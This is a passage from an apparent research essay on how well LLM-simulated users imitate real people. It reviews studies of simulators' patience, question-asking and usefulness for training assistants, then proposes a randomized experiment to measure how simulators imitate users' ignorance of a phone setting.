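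The differences on particular tasks were larger than the average difference. Tasks that had never succeeded with the simulator succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the first difference comes from how the tasks were selected, since a task that fails five times out of five will often succeed in later runs. Success also varied between groups of people. It was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst simulators.

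These results don't measure how well simulators imitate ignorance in particular. Participants and simulators received the same kind of task instructions, so both knew what they wanted and what they had ordered, and the participants were acting a part too. The simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their messages and people in 9.8%, but we can't tell from a count of questions what the user failed to understand. The larger comparison by Zhou and colleagues also measures general likeness to real users. In it, simulators pushed back less than people when a conversation went wrong and often rated the assistant more favourably.

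### Patience with a bad assistant

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) list unrealistic knowledge and unreasonable patience among the known faults of simulated users. Their experiment provides evidence about patience but does not measure knowledge. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with an assistant. Some got a helpful assistant and others got one designed to misread requests and search badly. Reported frustration averaged 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

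The researchers then built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only instructions, the second was also given three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was trained on the human conversations. The last two used only conversations between people and the good assistant. With the bad assistant, they still showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, and they resembled people more closely than the simulator with only instructions did.

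All three were still easy to recognise as simulated. A classifier trained to tell human from simulated conversations gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A much simpler program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. A simulator could therefore score well or badly on such a test because of its wording, whether or not it had the right gaps in its knowledge.

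### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

Another approach is to ask whether a simulator is useful. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulator used in training. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after training on messages real users had sent to chatbots.

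In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained against a role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no improvement. An assistant trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the assistant trained against the role-playing model. Each figure has a margin of about 4 points. On a separate set of 1,024 real conversations, adding personas and real opening messages made the role-playing simulator more useful, but still less useful than the simulator trained on real users' messages.

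Real users' messages differ from role-played ones in many ways, and the study did not test which of these differences mattered. The choice of simulator did not significantly affect results for mathematics and coding, where a user's lack of knowledge might seem most important. Suh and colleagues suspect that success there depends mostly on the assistant's problem-solving ability. A researcher could still use the design to study ignorance by training two assistants against simulators that differ only in whether the user knows a set of technical terms, then testing which assistant explains those terms better to beginners.

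### Finding people who don't know

People rarely lack exactly one piece of knowledge. Someone who has never heard of an access point name has probably never opened her phone's network settings either, and she may be older or less patient than someone who knows the term. Comparing people who know the term with people who don't would mix these differences together. The ten-question test in *KnowSim* sorts people by their general level, but it doesn't identify people with a single specified gap.

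Asking a customer about a gap in her knowledge can also close it. If she is asked "Do you know what an access point name is?", she learns that the term exists and may remember it when the assistant brings it up. If the researcher waits until after the chat, the assistant may already have explained the term. The researcher can instead hide the term in a long list that includes invented ones, as in the over-claiming questionnaire, or quiz a separate random sample from the same group. The separate sample estimates the share of people who know the term, but it doesn't identify which of the customers who chat know it.

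Reading the conversations afterwards is a poor substitute for asking the users. Meshi and colleagues found that outside readers' ratings of shoppers' frustration and satisfaction correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own reports. A reader may find it just as hard to tell whether a customer who writes "ok" has understood.

### A proposed study

The following design is a proposal. Instead of looking for people with and without a piece of knowledge, the researcher would give it to half of them at random:

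1. Recruit 600 people from a group in which few know what an access point name is, and confirm this by quizzing a separate sample.
2. Give everyone an emulated phone whose mobile data doesn't work. For half of them the fault is in the access point name, and for the other half it is in the invented twin, the "carrier bridge label".
3. Within each half, have a random half first read a page explaining the setting, and the rest a page of the same length about batteries.
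4. Have an assistant with a fixed script mention the setting at the same point in every chat, and later recommend a pointless factory reset.
5. Record who asks what the term means, who finds the right menu unaided, who accepts the reset and who leaves.
6. Run the simulator through the same four conditions. It gets the explanation in its prompt when it plays someone who read it, and otherwise an instruction that it does not know the setting.

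Let q be the share of users who ask what the term means. The effect of ignorance on this behaviour is

E = q(page about batteries) − q(page about the setting).

The researcher would compute E for people and for the simulator. A general tendency of the simulator to ask more questions would raise both values of q and largely cancel out, unless nearly everyone asks. If E is similar for people and the simulator with the invented setting, but much smaller for the simulator with the real one, stored knowledge is the likely cause. The responses of the people who read about batteries would also show how much people can infer from the real name alone, which the product-rating experiment could not measure.

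With 150 people in each condition and shares of around 60% and 80%, the 95% interval for E would extend about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. Sessions of 20 minutes would cost about $4,000 before fees, at the $20 an hour that Dou and colleagues paid.

The design works only for knowledge that fits on a page. A researcher can't take away a technician's years of practice, and shouldn't give children a misconception to study it. For those cases, the comparison has to use people who already differ in what they know, and who will also differ in other ways.
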